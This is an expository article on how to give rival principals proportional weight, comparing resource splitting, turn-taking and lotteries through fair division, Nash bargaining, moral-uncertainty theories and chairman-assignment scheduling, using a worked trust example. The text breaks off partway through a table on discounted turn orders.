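# Splitting resources, taking turns or drawing lots: three ways to give rival parties proportional weight

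## What does it mean to give rivals proportional weight?

Proportional weighting is a way to decide for several parties who want different things. Each party has a number for how much it should count, and the decision-maker tries to give each party a share in proportion to that number. Investors with unequal stakes in one company face this problem, and so do residents voting on a city budget. A single person can face it too, if she half believes two ethical theories that recommend different acts. Most of the theory comes from economics, particularly fair division (how to divide goods among people with claims on them) and social choice (how to turn many people's preferences into one decision).

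A *principal* is a person, group or moral theory whose aims a decision-maker should serve. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the word for individuals, companies or states that build or obtain an agent together, such as a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. A principal's *weight* is a number representing how much it should count, and all the principals' weights add up to 1. Its *share* is the fraction of the resources, time or probability it receives. A principal's share can differ greatly from its weight.

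Take two principals, Ana and Ben. Their aunt has left $1 million in a trust, and one trustee pays out $100,000 a year for ten years. Ana wants the money to go to clinics. Ben wants schools. The aunt gave Ana's wishes a weight of 0.6 and Ben's a weight of 0.4, but left no instructions on how to use the numbers. The trustee could do any of the following:

- Pay $60,000 to clinics and $40,000 to schools every year. This is a *resource partition*.
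- Let Ana direct the whole $100,000 in six of the years and Ben in the other four. This is *time-sharing*. In a variant, *domain division*, each of them permanently controls certain subject areas of decision.
- Make one random draw at the start, with a 60% chance that Ana directs the whole million and a 40% chance that Ben does. This is a *lottery for control*.

### A multiplier or a share

All of these methods treat 0.6 as a share. Economists more often treat a weight as a multiplier, so the trustee should maximise 0.6 times Ana's utility plus 0.4 times Ben's, where utility is a number for how well an outcome serves someone's aims. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. As Critch and Russell state it, when the principals hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy (one that nobody can improve for one principal without making another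 worse off) maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem guarantees that multipliers exist for each such policy but doesn't determine which policy to pick, so by itself it gives no reason to use the aunt's 0.6 and 0.4 as the multipliers.

Suppose Ana's utility is the fraction *x* of the money that goes to clinics, and Ben's is the remaining fraction, 1 − *x*. The weighted sum is then

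0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*.

The weighted sum keeps rising until *x* = 1, where Ana gets everything. It is 0.52 for a 60/40 division and 0.60 when Ana gets everything, so Ben gets nothing. He would also get nothing if Ana's weight were 0.51.

The result also depends on the units. If each dollar counts for twice as much on Ben's scale as on Ana's, the sum becomes 0.8 − 0.2*x*, and Ben gets everything. The result flips at a ratio of 1.5, where every division ties. Unless Ana and Ben have a common way to compare how much clinics matter to her with how much schools matter to him, an arbitrary choice of scale decides who gets the million.

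Diminishing returns make this less extreme. If utility is the square root of the money received, the weighted sum is highest when Ana gets about 69% and Ben 31%. Critch and Russell give an example in which each person values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and the cake can only be halved or given whole. With Ana and Ben's weights, giving Ana the whole cake scores 18, giving it to Ben scores 12, and splitting it evenly scores 20. The trustee would therefore halve the cake, and would give Ana all of it only if her weight exceeded two thirds. Multipliers of 0.6 and 0.4 can produce shares of 100/0, 69/31 or 50/50, depending on the shape of the utilities.

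Critch and Russell also prove that maximising the weighted sum amounts to solving a single decision problem that begins with a weighted coin flip, which settles whose utility counts but whose result the trustee does not see. This helps to explain the all-or-nothing behaviour, because anyone who has to bet on a hidden 60/40 coin does best to bet on the more likely side every time. Under a lottery for control, the trustee sees the result before acting, so it can serve whichever party the coin selects.

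The paper is mainly about another limit of fixed multipliers. Say Alice is 90% sure that a cake will turn out red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 27 by their own beliefs, compared with 20 from a guaranteed half. No fixed pair of multipliers, applied after the trustee has seen the cake, yields this policy. Critch and Russell conclude that the multipliers should move over time towards whichever principal predicted better. The aunt's numbers stay fixed because Ana and Ben agree about the facts and differ only in what they want.

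### One list, three readings

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives a convenient model of weights as shares. A *mixture* is a list of shares, one for each possible outcome, that add up to 1. Ana and Ben's mixture is 0.6 clinics and 0.4 schools. The shares can be probabilities in a lottery, portions of time, or portions of another resource such as money. A city might divide funds between a library and a concert hall, or a public television station might divide its airtime between languages. Each person in the model likes or dislikes each outcome, and her utility is the total share of the outcomes she likes. Ana's utility is therefore 0.6, the share for clinics, whether the shares are probabilities, time or money.

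In *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, Aziz (2020) considers two people with opposite preferences over two outcomes. They can toss a fair coin, give each outcome half the time or, if the decision recurs, choose each outcome equally often. Aziz calls these solutions mathematically equivalent because the probabilities, time shares and frequencies are the same numbers. He adds that a probability can also represent a fraction of a budget.

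That is a claim about the list, and we need two assumptions to get from it to the conclusion that Ana has reason to be indifferent between the readings.

The first is that her utility is linear in her share, so that the last $100,000 for clinics is worth as much to her as the first. Then a guaranteed $600,000 is worth exactly as much as a 60% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as the orthodox account of choice under risk, the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. This makes the value linear in probability, but utility need not be linear in money or time. In the cake example, a sure half is worth 20 and a 50% chance of the whole is worth only 15. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of their shares,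 a resource partition gives Ana 0.77 and Ben 0.63, while a lottery for control gives them 0.60 and 0.40, so both would rather divide the money. If small clinics are useless, the preference can reverse.

Time-sharing can match either the partition or the lottery, depending on how returns diminish. If they diminish over the whole decade, six full years of clinics are as good as ten years at 60%, so time-sharing matches the partition. If they diminish within each year, perhaps because the region has only so many nurses to hire at once, six full years give Ana an average of 0.60, the same as the lottery.

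The other assumption is that nothing else about the outcome matters to either of them. Ana can't care who goes first, or whether Ben might end up with nothing. She can have an *external preference*, meaning a preference about what happens in Ben's share, if it is simple enough. For example, if she thinks every dollar spent on schools does the same small amount of harm, the three methods are still equivalent, because the expected spending on schools is $400,000 under each. They are no longer equivalent if Ben can spend his years closing the clinics that Ana opened in hers.

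Economists who use the model know that the readings differ in practice. Aziz notes that people naturally dislike settling important decisions by coin toss, and suggests that the approach may be especially useful for time and budgets. *Fair mixing* intends its model for frequent, low-stakes decisions; for rare, weighty votes, it treats a single definite outcome as the ideal and randomisation as second best. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) points out that people judge a lottery after the draw, when there is only one winner. Lottery designers therefore have reason to limit the role of chance, whereas a fair budget spreads money widely so that every group gets something.

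### Moral theories as principals

The principals can also be moral theories. Moral uncertainty is doubt about right and wrong that would remain even if one knew all the other facts. Someone may know what a donation does for poor families and what it would do for farm animals, and still be unsure how much animal suffering counts. Her degree of belief in each moral theory, her *credence*, then serves as its weight. One response, "my favourite theory", is to follow whichever theory she finds most probable, so at 60/40 she follows the first theory in every decision. Another is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying the value each theory assigns to an act by her credence in that theory and adding up the results. This again uses the weight as a multiplier, and the problem of scale is worse here. Ana and Ben could at least talk about how much their projects mean to them,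 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is unclear what could make a unit of wrongness in one theory equal to a unit in a rival theory. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines an approach that uses weights as shares, in which imaginary agents for the theories receive a person's resources in proportion to her credence in each theory and then bargain with one another.

### Getting the weights back from a formula

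There is an objective that yields shares equal to the weights and does not depend on anyone's scale. The trustee takes the logarithm of each share before multiplying by the weight. With *s* for Ana's share, the quantity to maximise is

0.6 log *s* + 0.4 log(1 − *s*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/*s* = 0.4/(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.6. The function is concave, so this is its maximum. With any number of principals, weight divided by share must be the same for everyone at the maximum, since otherwise moving a little of the share from one principal to another would raise the total. Weights and shares both sum to 1, so each share equals its weight. The algebra is the same whether *s* is a fraction of the dollars, the years or the probability.

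Maximising this sum is the same as maximising *s*^0.6 × (1 − *s*)^0.4, the weighted Nash product, which goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) defines it in general as the product of the parties' values, each raised to the power of that party's entitlement. For Ana and Ben, the two objectives compare as follows.

| Ana's share | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash product |
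|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.510 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The product is zero whenever one party gets nothing, so the trustee always gives Ben something. Doubling Ben's scale only adds a constant to his logarithm, so it doesn't change the result. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) applies the formula to people who pool their money, weighting each person by their contribution. In one of its examples, maximising the plain sum of utilities would spend all the money on a project that one contributor finds unacceptable, so he would do better not to contribute. *Fair mixing* gives the same derivation for two camps of voters who like none of each other's outcomes, and a camp with 60% of the voters gets 60% of the mixture.

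Whether shares match weights depends on the starting point and on the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the weighted Nash product with credences as exponents, and measure each theory's gain from a "disagreement point". In ordinary bargaining, this is what the parties would have if talks failed. In the calculation for Ana and Ben, it is zero for both. If Ben could secure 20% of the money without an agreement, the formula would give him that 20% plus 40% of the rest, or 52%, and Ana would drop to 48% despite her larger weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that it is unclear what the disagreement point should be for moral theories.

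A good compromise also changes the answer. Suppose the trustee finds a health-education programme that Ana and Ben each value at 0.7, where 1 is their own favourite and 0 is the other's. Spending everything on it gives a Nash product of 0.7, compared with 0.51 for dividing the money 60/40. In an example with these numbers, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the compromise wins for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximising the weighted sum also selects the compromise. Shares match weights exactly only when the principals' aims are opposed and no compromise is worth choosing.

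Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use the formula to test whether splitting and drawing lots are interchangeable. James, a donor, is torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. If the value of each programme rises linearly with spending, maximising expected choiceworthiness either sends his whole budget to one of them or leaves every division tied. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split, and the Nash product seems to support them, since maximising it gives each programme a share equal to his credence in the theory behind it. But flipping a coin weighted by the same credences, and giving the winner the whole budget, has the same Nash product, because the formula takes the logarithm of each theory's expected value before the flip. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy to flip the coin. They suggest that value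 may not be linear in such cases, or that splitting may be no better than giving everything to one programme. They tentatively rank the bargaining approach below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

### Where the methods come apart

The trust is an easy case because its money divides to the cent and its ten years divide into six and four. Other cases raise questions that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't settle. What if a clinic costs $80,000 a year to run, so that $60,000 a year is too little to run one? How far behind may Ben fall while he waits for his turn, and what does he have left if he loses the only draw? Could he get more by lying about what he wants? Could Ana use her years in charge to sign contracts that limit what he can do in his? And if the trustee is a single AI system, can it keep two sets of aims apart, switch between them on schedule, or run a draw that both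 Ana and Ben have reason to trust?

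## How does splitting resources work?

In a resource partition, the trustee first divides the resources among the principals in proportion to their weights. Each principal then works out how it would spend its share. Before any money leaves the trust, the principals may trade, and they will whenever a deal leaves everyone in it better off than spending alone. In Ana and Ben's case, $60,000 a year goes to clinics and $40,000 to schools. They won't trade as long as each cares about only one project, because neither has anything to offer the other.

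### A budget for each moral theory

Philosophers have worked out this method in most detail for moral uncertainty, with credences as the weights. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give the example of Jane, who intends to donate her fortune. She has some credence in a moral theory on which she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and some in a theory on which she should support local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should split the money according to her credences. On this view, which they call Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

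They add that two features of the case help make the split attractive. Soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, so funding one doesn't undo the work of the other. Both theories also treat this donation as high-stakes compared with the other decisions Jane expects to face. If only one theory did, Kaczmarek and colleagues think it would seem appropriate, at least at first sight, to give that theory priority here.

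Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a fuller version, the Property Rights Theory. Lloyd imagines an economic agent for each moral theory. Each agent is certain that its theory is true and owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. It can spend its share on anything the person could, and it can sign contracts with other agents. An act is appropriate if it results from the agents' combined choices in equilibrium. In Lloyd's test case, an investment banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. The two agents have nothing to trade, so she gives 60% to health and 40% to climate. The joint paper keeps this structure under the name Moral Marketplace Theory, but uses a different rule for settling trades.

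According to both papers, no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports the proportional split. "My favourite theory" sends all of the banker's money to health, and maximising expected choiceworthiness usually sends everything to one cause too. Lloyd himself qualifies the claim for Nash bargaining, since at least two versions of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's proposal do support 60/40 if the value of each cause rises linearly with spending.

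Bargaining arguments stop supporting a proportional split when value is not linear in spending. Suppose the value of health spending grows with its square root, the value of climate spending is linear, and a lottery weighted by credence decides if the agents fail to agree. The health agent would then accept a sure 36% of the money in place of a 60% chance of all of it, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. This weakens its bargaining position, and the Nash formula gives health only about half the money rather than 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because of its attitude to risk.

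Under the Property Rights Theory, the curves make no difference in this case because each agent starts with dollars rather than a chance of getting them. But Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their model "builds in" Proportionality as the default, so someone who doesn't share their intuition about Jane can't learn from the model that she ought to split. That person would have to be persuaded by its other advantages.

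### Trading after the split

Ana and Ben do have something to trade if the trustee can fund the health-education programme described earlier, which each of them values at 0.7 times their own favourite. If each gets one point for every $1,000 spent on their favourite, $100,000 gives Ana 60 points and Ben 40 without a trade. If they put all the money into the programme, each gets 70.

Other deals also beat the split. Ana could ask for some clinic money too, and Ben would still come out ahead as long as clinics got less than about $42,900. They therefore need a rule for choosing among the deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues use an unweighted Nash product, which multiplies Ana's gain over the untraded split by Ben's. Lloyd wants a rule that also works for moral theories that don't treat risk as expected utility theory requires, and he tentatively adopts one he calls Position Maximin. Only deals that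 leave nobody worse off than the split, and for which no alternative would make everyone better off, are eligible. Each party ranks these deals, and the rule selects the one whose lowest position in any party's ranking is highest. For Ana and Ben, this is the midpoint of the range.

| Rule | Clinics | Schools | Programme | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 60 | 40 |
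| Weighted Nash product, measured from zero | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Nash product of gains over the split | $4,800 | $0 | $95,200 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| Position Maximin | $14,300 | $0 | $85,700 | 74.3 | 60 |

Ana and Ben both gain under every rule. Ana does better when the rule starts from the split, because her larger endowment gives her more to fall back on. The weights guarantee each principal a minimum, and the bargaining rule determines who gets the rest. None of this requires a common scale for Ana's and Ben's points.

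The gains can be larger when the principals' favourite projects work against each other. In another of their cases, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or bed nets against malaria. Each theory gives 10 points to spending everything on its favourite project, −10 to spending everything on its rival's, and 3 to spending everything on nets. An even split between fertility and contraception scores zero on both theories, so the two agents do better to agree on nets, even though each rates nets less than a third as highly as its first choice. Bargains like this depend on external preferences, which cause problems when the principals can't make a deal.

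Agents can also exchange one resource for another. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who has to decide how to spend her working life and where to donate. Suppose one of her theories implies that the world most needs climate researchers like her, and the other implies that it most needs donations to global health. The health agent can sell some of its share of her working hours to the climate agent for money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would justify, works the remaining hours in a well-paid job, and donates all her money to health.

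### Funders and software

Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as a real example of splitting. Under its approach, *worldview diversification*, the organisation divides its credence among several worldviews (sets of positions on both moral and factual questions) and allocates some resources to each. On November 18, 2025, it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said that its mission remained the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a newsletter about the launch, Jeremy Klemin listed worldview diversification first among the concepts "essential to our grantmaking".

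This is evidence that a large funder divides its money between moral outlooks, but weaker evidence that it does so in proportion to its credence in each. Many different budgets would give "some resources" to each worldview, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call the stated rationale somewhat imprecise and the match with Proportionality apparent.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the Moral Parliament Tool, software for people deciding how to divide charitable funds under moral uncertainty. The user fills an imaginary parliament with delegates in proportion to her credence in each worldview. The organisation's *Metanormative Methods* describes the tool's options. Under the one called Moral Marketplace, every delegate receives a slice of the budget and allocates it as its worldview would, and the tool adds up the allocations. Each worldview therefore controls a share of the budget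 that matches the user's credence in it.

By default, the tool assumes that a project's benefits grow with the square root of its funding, so even a single delegate will usually spread its slice over several projects. To see the effect on Ana and Ben's numbers, give Ana six delegates and Ben four. Suppose Ana's delegates rate clinics at 2 and schools at 1, Ben's do the reverse, and the benefit of a project is its rating times the square root of the money it gets. A delegate does best by dividing its slice in proportion to the squares of the ratings, which is 4 to 1. Clinics then receive

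0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

of the budget, and schools receive 0.44. Without diminishing returns, every delegate would put its whole slice into its favourite, and the result would be 60/40 again. The calculation assumes that delegates don't cut their spending on a project because others already fund it.

The tool also has a Nash Bargaining option, which changes the budget only if the delegates find a deal. Rethink Priorities reports that this happens somewhat rarely. This is because a deal has to leave both delegates better off. If two delegates with $100 each pool their money in a shared second choice, each gives up $100 of spending on its favourite and gets $200 of spending on the second choice. Both gain only if the second choice is more than half as good as the favourite. The health-education programme meets this condition because it is 0.7 times as good. Rethink Priorities expects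 few projects to meet it when one worldview focuses on animals, another on people alive today and a third on future generations.

Rethink Priorities also questions how well the model fits a single person. The model literally describes an organisation whose departments control their own budgets. It is odder to imagine that a belief someone holds with 10% confidence controls a tenth of her actions, particularly when another of her beliefs supports the opposite action.

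### Does a fixed split ignore the stakes?

An obvious objection to a fixed split is that it reflects each principal's weight but ignores how much each stands to gain. Even if Ben's schools would transform a region and Ana's clinics would barely improve one, the trustee would still divide the money 60/40.

Lloyd's main answer is that principals can trade across decisions. In his example, a person with 50% credence in each of two theories has 100 units to spend now and will get another 100 later. The first theory gives 10 points per unit spent on a project available only now, and 1 point per unit spent on a project available only later. The second theory reverses these scores. Both give 2 points per unit spent on a third project, which is available at both times.

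Without a contract, each agent controls 50 units on each occasion and spends them on the best project available at the time. The 10-point projects get 50 units each and the third project gets 100, so each theory scores 500 + 200 + 50 = 750. The agents can instead agree to trade, each giving up its 50 units on the occasion when it has little at stake in return for the other's 50 units when it has a lot at stake. All 100 units now go to the first theory's favourite and all 100 later go to the second theory's favourite, so each theory scores 1,000 + 100 = 1,100.

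This makes the split sensitive to stakes, but only to how much a decision matters to a principal compared with that principal's other decisions. Every principal still has to give something up to gain extra influence. If Ben faces only one decision and has nothing Ana wants, he can't get a larger share, however good his schools are.

The answer also depends on how many decisions go into one negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. Where the money goes matters much more under one, and not killing matters much more under the other. If she treats the two choices as one decision, the Nash solution is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction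 risk, so each theory prevails on the choice that matters more under it. If she treats them separately, there is nothing to trade, and the solution to each is an even chance of either option.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover every plan the person is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can decide on both choices at once, so the combined answer applies. Lloyd lets the agents sign conditional contracts for choices nobody can yet foresee in detail, in which one agent gives up resources now in return for resources later if a certain kind of decision comes up.

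These contracts are less secure than ordinary ones. Lloyd holds that what is appropriate now depends on the contracts the agents would have signed if the person had always had her present credences and evidence. In one of his examples, there is a 20% chance that the person will receive another 100 units. One agent gives up something now as insurance against how the other would spend them, and the contract reserves 75.21 of the new units for a project the insured agent prefers. If the units arrive, Lloyd recalculates the contract as though everyone had known they would, and the figure falls to 55.04. He argues that people shouldn't act on out-of-date evidence. That is defensible for imaginary agents inside one person's head, but two real people who had bought and sold insurance would call it a broken promise, so this part of the theory doesn't carry over easily to Ana and Ben.

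Lloyd has a second answer for cases where the stakes are higher under one theory than another. Two versions of a theory could rank all options the same way, but with differences in value a hundred times larger in one version. Under the Property Rights Theory, moving credence from the milder version to the amplified one changes nothing. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks units of value make sense only within a single moral theory.

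Lloyd's best evidence comes from comparing two utilitarian theories, one concerned with total happiness and the other with average happiness. Suppose a unit of total happiness matters as much on the first theory as a unit of average happiness does on the second. If the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves, the change matters 12 billion times more on the total theory than on the average theory. Lloyd finds this implausible.

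Other pairs of theories look easier to compare. In a leading book on moral uncertainty, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe two utilitarian theories that differ only in whether animals count, and argue that saving a human life must matter equally on both. Lloyd replies that the theories don't really agree about humans, since only one of them ever allows harming a human to benefit animals, but he admits he has no conclusive argument. A bad exchange rate for one pair also doesn't show that every pair lacks a good one.

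The reply is even weaker when the principals are people. Ana and Ben can visit the clinics and schools and may well agree about where the money would do more good. If they agree, a trustee who keeps to 60/40 needs some other reason, such as the aunt's instructions or each one's right to a share.

Ignoring the stakes also protects against extreme claims. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is almost certain that she should pay to save a child from malaria, but has a tiny credence in a religion that says another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If a saved soul is worth vastly more than a saved life, she may have to give that charity her whole budget when she multiplies credence by stakes. Under a partition, a theory with 0.1% of her credence starts with 0.1% of her money.

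### The case for concentrating resources

Advocates of maximising expected choiceworthiness reject the split for a different reason: it seems to waste value. Kaczmarek and colleagues work through the numbers for Jane. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If *d* is the percentage of her money that goes to deworming, the values on the two theories are 100 + 4*d* and 500 − 4*d*. The credence-weighted average is

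0.6(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4(500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

It rises all the way to *d* = 100, where it reaches 340. The proportional split scores 308, about 9% less.

The usual argument for following this average is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. Expected utility theory is the standard way to handle that uncertainty, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral uncertainty should be handled in the same way. The analogy also makes the split look like a familiar mistake. Lloyd cites evidence that many people divide their savings evenly among whatever funds they are offered, so someone offered four bond funds and one stock fund often puts four fifths into bonds. The intuition that donations should be split might come from the same habit.

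Lloyd reports that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about dividing savings, but this will persuade only people who find the same. His arguments against the analogy itself are better. A gambler who bets on a die repeatedly can expect the results to average out, which supports maximising expected value in each bet. Moral theories don't average out like this, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of exactly the same type. Moral theories also differ on how cautious to be with ordinary risks. By the analogy, someone unsure how to treat risk should be equally unsure how to treat moral uncertainty, then unsure how to treat that second uncertainty, and so on without end.

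These arguments weaken the case for concentrating resources but don't establish the case for splitting them. Many people maximise expected value in one-off decisions too, where nothing averages out. Kaczmarek and colleagues claim only that the analogy leaves the question open, and that someone with several moral theories may reasonably look for the best compromise between them rather than the best bet on which is true. The dispute depends largely on that choice and on whether values on different theories share a scale, since without a shared scale Jane has no average to maximise.

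The two approaches can lead to similar budgets. Jane's figures assume that her last dollar does as much good as her first, which is reasonable for a donor who is small compared with the charities she supports. If the benefits grow with the square root of spending instead, the expected value becomes 3.4 times the square root of deworming's share plus 2.6 times the square root of the soup kitchens' share. It is highest when deworming gets about 63% and soup kitchens get 37%. This split is close to 60/40 only because of the numbers in this example. Deworming would get about 57% if each theory favoured its own cause by two to one, and about 66% at ten to one. A funder large enough to run into diminishing returns has a reason to spread its money even if it rejects Proportionality, so we can't tell from a diversified budget alone which principle the funder follows.

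## How does taking turns or dividing subject areas work?

A resource partition suits Ana and Ben because clinics and schools can run side by side. But a union of states can have only one chairman at a time, and a trust can have only one set of hiring rules. Here the decision-maker can use time-sharing or domain division, which divide control instead of money.

Under time-sharing, the weights determine how many turns each principal gets, but not the order. If Ana directs the trust for the first six years and Ben for the last four, the totals are right after ten years. But at the end of year six, Ben has had no turns, though his weight entitles him to 2.4. The gap between the turns a principal has had so far and the turns its weight entitles it to is called its *deviation*, and a good schedule keeps this small throughout.

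### Keeping the schedule close to the weights

Mathematicians know this as the *chairman assignment problem*. Robert Tijdeman described it in 1980 as the problem of a union of states that selects a chairman every year and wants each state's running total of chairmen to stay proportional to its weight. Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem*, trace its history. In 1972, Harald Niederreiter proved that a schedule for *m* parties can keep every deviation within *m* − 1 turns, and he conjectured that one turn would be enough. Tijdeman proved the conjecture, and H. G. Meijer then found the exact limit:

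1 − 1/(2*m* − 2) turns.

The limit is half a turn for two principals, three quarters for three and about 0.94 for ten. It stays below one turn for any number of principals, and no smaller limit works for every set of weights.

*Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (Liu and Reis, 2025) gives an example of why three principals can't always all be kept within less than three quarters of a turn of their entitlements. Entitlements in this version can change from turn to turn. Suppose Ana and Ben are each entitled to a quarter of the first turn and Cara to half of it, and Ana and Ben are then entitled to half each of the second. If Ana or Ben takes the first turn, that person is immediately three quarters of a turn ahead. If Cara takes it, Ana and Ben are each entitled to a total of three quarters of a turn by the end of the second, but only one of them can take the second turn,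 so the other is three quarters of a turn behind.

The early proofs showed that good schedules exist but not how to build them. Tijdeman published a practical algorithm in 1980, and Liu and Reis generalise it as the *earliest deadline algorithm*. Before each turn, the trustee works out each principal's claim, which is its total entitlement up to and including this turn, minus the turns it has already taken. The trustee then does the following:

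- Consider only principals with a claim of at least 1/(2*m* − 2) of a turn.
- For each of them, find the deadline, which is the turn on which the claim would reach the limit of 1 − 1/(2*m* − 2) if the principal kept getting nothing.
- Give the turn to the one with the earliest deadline.

The minimum claim stops anyone from getting too far ahead, because a principal with a claim of at least 1/(2*m* − 2) is at most 1 − 1/(2*m* − 2) ahead after taking a turn. The deadlines stop anyone from falling too far behind. Suppose someone did fall behind by more than the limit. At the last turn that went to a principal whose deadline still lay in the future, every principal whose deadline has now arrived had too small a claim to be considered. Every turn since has gone to one of those principals. For any of them to be past the limit now, their combined entitlement since then would have to exceed the number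 of turns in that period, which is impossible because all the entitlements together add up to one per turn.

For Ana and Ben, the minimum claim and the limit are both half a turn. The algorithm produces this schedule:

| Turn | Ana's claim | Ben's claim | Who takes it | Ana's deviation afterwards | Ben's deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Ana | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Ben | −0.2 | +0.2 |
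| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Ana | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Ben | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Ana | 0 | 0 |

After five turns, Ana and Ben have each had exactly their proportional share, and the pattern repeats. Neither is ever more than 0.4 of a turn ahead or behind. No other order does better, because the first turn alone puts them 0.4 of a turn off if Ana takes it and 0.6 if Ben does. If the trustee flipped a weighted coin every year instead, the gap between each person's turns and their proportional share could grow much larger.

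The deadlines don't matter here because only one of the two has a large enough claim on each of these turns. They matter with three principals. If Ana has a weight of 0.6, Ben 0.3 and Cara 0.1, and the first four turns went to Ana, Ben, Ana and Ana, then Ben and Cara now each have a claim of half a turn. Ben's claim would pass the limit of three quarters on turn six and Cara's on turn eight, so Ben goes next.

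### Unequal turns and unknown futures

Some years matter more than others. Suppose the trust pays out $100,000 in most years but $300,000 in one. Liu and Reis (2026) prove that the same limit holds if we multiply it by the importance of the largest turn. With two principals, the trustee can therefore always keep each one's control over spending within $150,000 of its entitlement. The algorithm is fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the problem.

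The theorem assumes that Ana and Ben agree on how important each turn is. If a year matters twice as much to Ana as to Ben, no single number can represent its importance to both, and Liu and Reis leave that case as an open problem. They also show that the limit applies only to totals counted from the first turn. With weights of 0.01, 0.48 and 0.51 over 100 turns, every schedule contains a stretch of consecutive turns in which one party gets at least 1.32 turns too many or too few. A principal who starts counting halfway through may therefore see a larger gap than one who counts from the beginning.

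The algorithm also needs to know future entitlements in order to work out the deadlines. This is easy when the weights are fixed, but a trustee who followed Critch and Russell in shifting weight towards whoever predicted events better wouldn't know next year's entitlements. Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues (2005), in *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm in Carpool and Chairman Assignment*, prove that the best rule is then to give each turn to the principal with the largest claim. The largest deviation it allows is

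1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*,

which grows roughly as the logarithm of *m*. It is still half a turn for two principals, but about 4.2 turns for a hundred, where a trustee who knew the future could stay below one.

An example with four principals shows why no rule can do better. Each is entitled to a quarter of the first turn. Whoever gets it has no entitlement to later turns, so the other three are each entitled to a third of the second. After that turn, the two who still haven't had one are each entitled to half of the third. One of them gets no turns, despite being entitled to a total of 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.08. The trustee can't avoid this, because the later entitlements depend on choices it has already made.

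### When later turns are worth less

So far, a turn in year nine has counted as much as one in year one. But people often prefer to have their turn sooner, and they have good reason to if the arrangement might collapse. A *discount factor* measures how much value a turn keeps for each year it is delayed. If it is 0.9, a turn next year is worth 90% as much as a turn this year, and a turn the year after is worth 81% as much. The same numbers apply to an arrangement with a 90% chance of surviving from each year to the next.

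Suppose the trust runs forever and Ana and Ben have the same discount factor. If that factor is 0.9 and all the turns together are worth 1, the first turn is worth 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. Can the trustee find an order of turns that gives Ana exactly 0.6 of the total value?

Sylvain Sorin proved in 1986 that, for any mixture of outcomes, some fixed sequence of them reproduces it exactly if the discount factor is high enough. Fudenberg and Maskin restate his result in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (1991). With *m* outcomes to mix, a discount factor above 1 − 1/*m* is enough. This threshold is 0.5 for two outcomes and 0.9 for ten.

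The algorithm starts by giving each principal a claim equal to its weight. Each turn goes to the principal with the largest remaining claim, and the trustee subtracts the value of the turn from that claim. At a discount factor of 0.9, it begins like this:

| Turn | Value of the turn | Ana's claim | Ben's claim | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.400 | Ana |
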